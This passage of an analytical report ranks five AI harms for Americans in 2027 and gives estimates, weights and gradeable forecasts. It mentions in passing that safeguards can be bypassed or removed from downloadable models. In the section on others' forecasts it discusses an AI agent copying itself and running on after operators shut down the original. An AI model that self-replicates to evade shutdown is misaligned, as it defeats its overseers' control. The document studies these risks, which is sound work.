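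So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI hinders) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI thought less of AI by the end than they had in the second week.

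Bengio and colleagues list the remaining obstacles as getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Some experts think the last obstacle is overstated. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that companies get a false sense of security from assuming that attackers need hands-on know-how. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. Explosives are a different problem from biology, and one man's success is little evidence of how many others failed. But the trial gives their argument some support, since five novices managed the core tasks without AI.

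The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each new model, describing the model's tests and risks. The cards use two thresholds for these weapons. A model passes the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

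In mid-2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as past the lower threshold as a precaution and again judged that it fell short of the higher one. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe with safeguards as "low, but still not negligible".

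Poor judgement is the main weakness holding these models back. Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Testers who knew the subject caught these mistakes, but others carried them forward. This suggests that current models help trained people more than novices, a question that Bengio and colleagues describe as still in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the November version's results a modest improvement and quotes its card, which still reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz agrees that this version falls short of the higher threshold but doubts that these tests would give warning before a model passes it. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers reached a similar view of the September model and thought that this level of testing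 would probably be too shallow for stronger ones.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. But OpenAI and Google also added safeguards in 2025 because of their tests for these weapons, so Anthropic's concern isn't unusual.

The low rating depends on the safeguards working. The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, although one model took its experts 40 times as much effort to bypass as another released six months earlier. Safeguards can also be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company's filters failed to cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Downloadable models are a bigger problem, because users can remove the protections. The institute put these models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If the lag is the same in biology,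 which nobody has shown, people could download a model similar to Mythos 5 without its safeguards early in 2027.

Somebody may already be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five such cases, all involving research that could also have had legitimate uses. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company didn't name the researchers or their institutions, so outsiders can't tell in how many of the five cases the researchers meant harm.

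An attacker would also have to act before the end of 2027, which means equipping a laboratory in secret and succeeding where most of the trial's novices failed, even though their laboratory was well stocked. An attack that year would therefore most likely come from a group that has already started. This path from existing systems to harm is just plausible enough to keep the entry on the list, with its likelihood given as a range.

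### The estimates

The next table gives estimates of how many Americans each hazard will harm. All the figures are judgements, and the last column gives the basis for each. For the first four rows, the range from the low to the high value is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Hazard | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1 million | A guess that 1% of about 21 million teenagers become victims in a year |
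| Companion chatbots | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 12% of teenagers use them for emotional support; a guess that 1% of those come to serious harm |
| AI-run cyberattacks | 13,000 | 130,000 | 1.3 million | Losses of $600 million, converted at $4,500 a person |
| Voice-cloned fraud | 15,000 | 106,000 | 750,000 | Gallup's survey and FBI complaints, projected to 2027 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | 0 | 1 million | No known attack so far; the high value is about the American death toll from Covid-19 |

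The figures in the first two rows have the weakest support. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* cites an estimate that 15% of British adults have seen pornographic deepfakes, but that figure counts viewers, not victims. For chatbots, the 12% comes from a survey, but the 1% is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The $600 million figure for cyberattacks is based on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which imply about $30 billion in reported losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2027. The example assumes that a tenth of those losses come from break-ins and that AI agents run a fifth of the break-ins.

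Each of the first four hazards is almost certain to harm somebody in 2027, so the chance of any harm does little to distinguish them. The next table therefore gives the chance of a bad case for each, which is again a judgement.

| Hazard | Worst case considered | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Over a million teenage victims | 1% | 5% | 15% | Top of the range in the previous table |
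| Companion chatbots | Over 100 deaths | 2% | 15% | 40% | A guess of one death per 1,000 serious cases |
| AI-run cyberattacks | Ten deaths after hospitals or power supplies fail | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | Break-ins are common, but investigators rarely trace deaths to them |
| Voice-cloned fraud | Losses over $5 billion | 1% | 4% | 10% | Top of the range for losses |
| Biological weapons | A million deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 | MIT's survey, heavily discounted |

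The high value for biology is based on a forecast by MIT's experts, who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risk doubles every year, the chance for 2027 is about 1.5%. If a third of that risk is biological, and two-fifths of biological catastrophes would kill a million Americans, the chance of one that deadly is 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

A sceptic might say 1 in 10 million. The middle value is the average of that figure and the high value, 1 in 500, weighted by how believable each one is. If the high value has a 1% chance of being right, the average is about 0.01 × 1/500, or 1 in 50,000, because the sceptic's figure adds almost nothing. The entry's place in the ranking therefore depends mostly on that 1%, and the only evidence for it is the tests described above.

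### Three orders from the same estimates

This example measures harm in points so that stolen money, fake sexual images and deaths can be compared. One point is the harm of losing $4,500, the average loss in Gallup's survey of scam victims. A death counts as 2,000 points, which is roughly the $10 million value American regulators place on a life divided by $4,500. A fake sexual image counts as 3 points, and serious harm from a chatbot counts as 10, including 2 for the small chance of death. Someone else could reasonably choose quite different weights.

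Calculating expected harm also requires means rather than middle values. The mean is about 1.6 times the middle value when a range extends by a factor of five in each direction, as for sexual images, and about 2.7 times when it extends by a factor of ten, as for chatbots and cyberattacks. The mean loss from fraud is about $1 billion.

| Hazard | Mean number harmed | Points each | Share that AI adds | Expected harm in points |
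|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 323,000 | 3 | All | 970,000 |
| Companion chatbots | 67,000 | 10 | All | 670,000 |
| AI-run cyberattacks | 355,000 | 1 | Half | 180,000 |
| Voice-cloned fraud | 222,000 | 1 | Half | 110,000 |
| Biological weapons | 20 deaths | 2,000 | All | 40,000 |

The halves are also guesses. Fraudsters posed as relatives before they could clone voices, and the NCSC found that attackers mostly use their new agents to do familiar things faster.

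Later danger is how much the events of 2027 will raise the chance of a disaster that kills a million people in some later year. Biological weapons rank first, at perhaps 0.1 percentage points, because each downloadable model that matches Mythos 5 would stay available permanently. Cyberattacks rank second, at 0.05 points, partly because a thief who stole a closed model could run it without its safeguards. The other three add too little to rank separately.

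A warning in a national newspaper would reduce harm from chatbots the most. Parents can respond right away by asking their child about chatbots, so suppose the warning averts 5% of the harm, or about 34,000 points. It might avert 2% of the harm from sexual images, about 19,000 points, since other people's children make most of them. Families can agree on a password to guard against cloned voices, which might prevent 3% of losses, or about 6,700 points. For cyberattacks, 1% seems generous, because companies have heard the advice to update their software many times; that would be about 3,600 points. The percentages for cloned voices and cyberattacks apply to all losses, including those AI didn't add. The warning wouldn't reduce the danger from biological weapons, because newspaper readers can do nothing about them.

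| Hazard | Harm done in 2027 | Later danger | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 1 | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| AI-run cyberattacks | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Voice-cloned fraud | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 5 (could be 1 to 5) | 1 | 5 |

No entry keeps the same place in all three orders. Biological weapons move the most, ranking last in two orders and first in the other. The two hazards to young people hold the top two places except when the question is about later danger, where they fall to the bottom with fraud. Cyberattacks are never first or last, which makes them the safest choice for a compiler who doesn't know which question readers are asking, but that is a poor reason to choose them.

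### Changing one weight and one probability

Halving the weight for a fake sexual image, from 3 points to 1.5, cuts that entry's expected harm to about 485,000 points and puts chatbots first. Doubling the weight doesn't change the ranking, since the entry already leads. The top two should therefore share a tier.

The probability to test is the 1% chance that the high estimate for biological weapons is right. Raising it to 10% makes the likelihood of the worst case 1 in 5,000. Expected deaths then rise from 20 to 200 and expected harm rises to 400,000 points, which moves the entry from fifth to third. It would rank first if the likelihood were above about 1 in 2,000. A reader who trusts MIT's panel will rank it first, and one who trusts the sceptic will leave it last, so a published list should show the entry's full range of ranks.

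The rank of chatbots is nearly as sensitive. If 0.1% rather than 1% of the teenagers who rely on them come to serious harm, chatbots drop from second to fourth.

### Forecasts that someone can grade

Most of these harms have no official count, so the forecasts have to use whatever someone will publish. All the forecasts are for the United States in 2027.

| Forecast | Probability | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
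| At least 2% of teenagers say that someone made a fake sexual image of them in the past year | 25% | The first national survey covering 2027 by Thorn, a child-safety organisation |
| At least 18% of teenagers use AI companions for emotional support | 55% | Common Sense Media, which ran the 2025 survey that found 12% |
| At least ten minors die or suffer injury after a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 40% | The AI Incident Database on 30 June 2028 |
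| A federal agency blames AI agents for an attack that interrupts care at a hospital | 40% | A statement from the FBI or CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, by 31 March 2028 |
| Victims report losing at least $10 million to "distress" scams involving AI | 55% | The FBI's internet crime report for 2027 |
| Prosecutors charge someone with using AI in an attempt to make a biological weapon | 15% | Justice Department announcements in 2027 |

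The two survey forecasts are void if nobody has published a suitable survey by the end of 2028. The 25% is about the chance that the true rate is above 2%, based on the range for sexual images. The other probabilities are direct judgements.

The biological forecast concerns a failed attempt because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between probabilities as small as those for mass death.

The list also needs a forecast about the harms it leaves out. There is a 90% chance that some AI harm not among these five will cost Americans more in 2027 than cloned-voice calls will. Investment videos with a cloned celebrity are the obvious candidate, and the FBI's report should show whether the forecast was right.

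### What others have forecast for 2027

Published forecasts for 2027 hardly overlap with this list. The State of AI Report has nine open forecasts, none of them about children, sexual images, phone fraud or biology. It lists three under safety, all of which relate to the cyberattack entry.

A leading laboratory's closed model could be stolen in an AI-led attack. A probability of about 3% seems right for a theft that becomes public in 2027. An agent already in use could also copy itself elsewhere and keep running after its operators shut down the original. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models' success rate on its self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it had seen no model try this unprompted. Perhaps 7% is reasonable for this event, because the forecast requires a real escape and somebody to document it.

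The third prediction is that American laboratories will officially launch products to defend against attacks by advanced AI. This is already close to true. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity to apply for the company's less restricted model. A probability of around 95% seems fair. Applying the editors' 48% hit rate to all three predictions would greatly overstate the probability of the first two and understate that of the third.

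Most of the other six concern business, law and research. One is that a regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal share-price move on many retail investors' AI agents placing similar orders. That would be a real harm, and the regulator's or exchange's statement would settle the forecast. Another is, in full, "AGI 2027". AGI usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work, but the forecast includes no definition or test, so nobody can grade it.

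The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" also runs through 2027. It is compatible with this list because the first entry only requires agents to do most of the work of a break-in.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives no probabilities, but its priorities differ from the ranking by harm done in 2027. It calls crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns today. It groups companion chatbots with effects on jobs and education, and describes current harm from that group as limited.

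The disagreement is partly about evidence. The conference relies on model tests, expert opinion and media reports of incidents. The OECD's monitor counted about 2,700 incidents in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces such a report. But the conference may turn out to be right, because ranking chatbots second rests on an untested guess.

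### News that should change the order

A good survey of teenagers would change the list more than any single disaster would. If a year-long survey showed that heavy users of companion chatbots were no worse off than similar teenagers, chatbots should fall below fraud. If a survey showed that 3% of teenagers had been depicted in fake nudes, sexual images would clearly rank first, even if their weight were halved.

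A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the most useful news about biological weapons. A result above 2.62, the top of the 2025 range, would be a good reason to raise the estimate from 1% to 10% and move biological weapons to third. So would a company's announcement that a model has passed the higher threshold, if the model's weights then leaked or somebody released a downloadable equivalent. Another report of blocked accounts should change the estimate much less, because it could reflect better detection as easily as more attempts.

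Cyberattacks should move up if agents shut down several hospitals at once, or if insurers report that break-ins by agents cost far more than $600 million. Voice cloning should move up if the FBI's report for 2026, due during 2027, shows that losses to AI "distress" scams were several times the $5 million lost in 2025. It should move down if banks start routinely holding suspicious payments. A rise in the OECD's count alone should not change the rank of any of the five.
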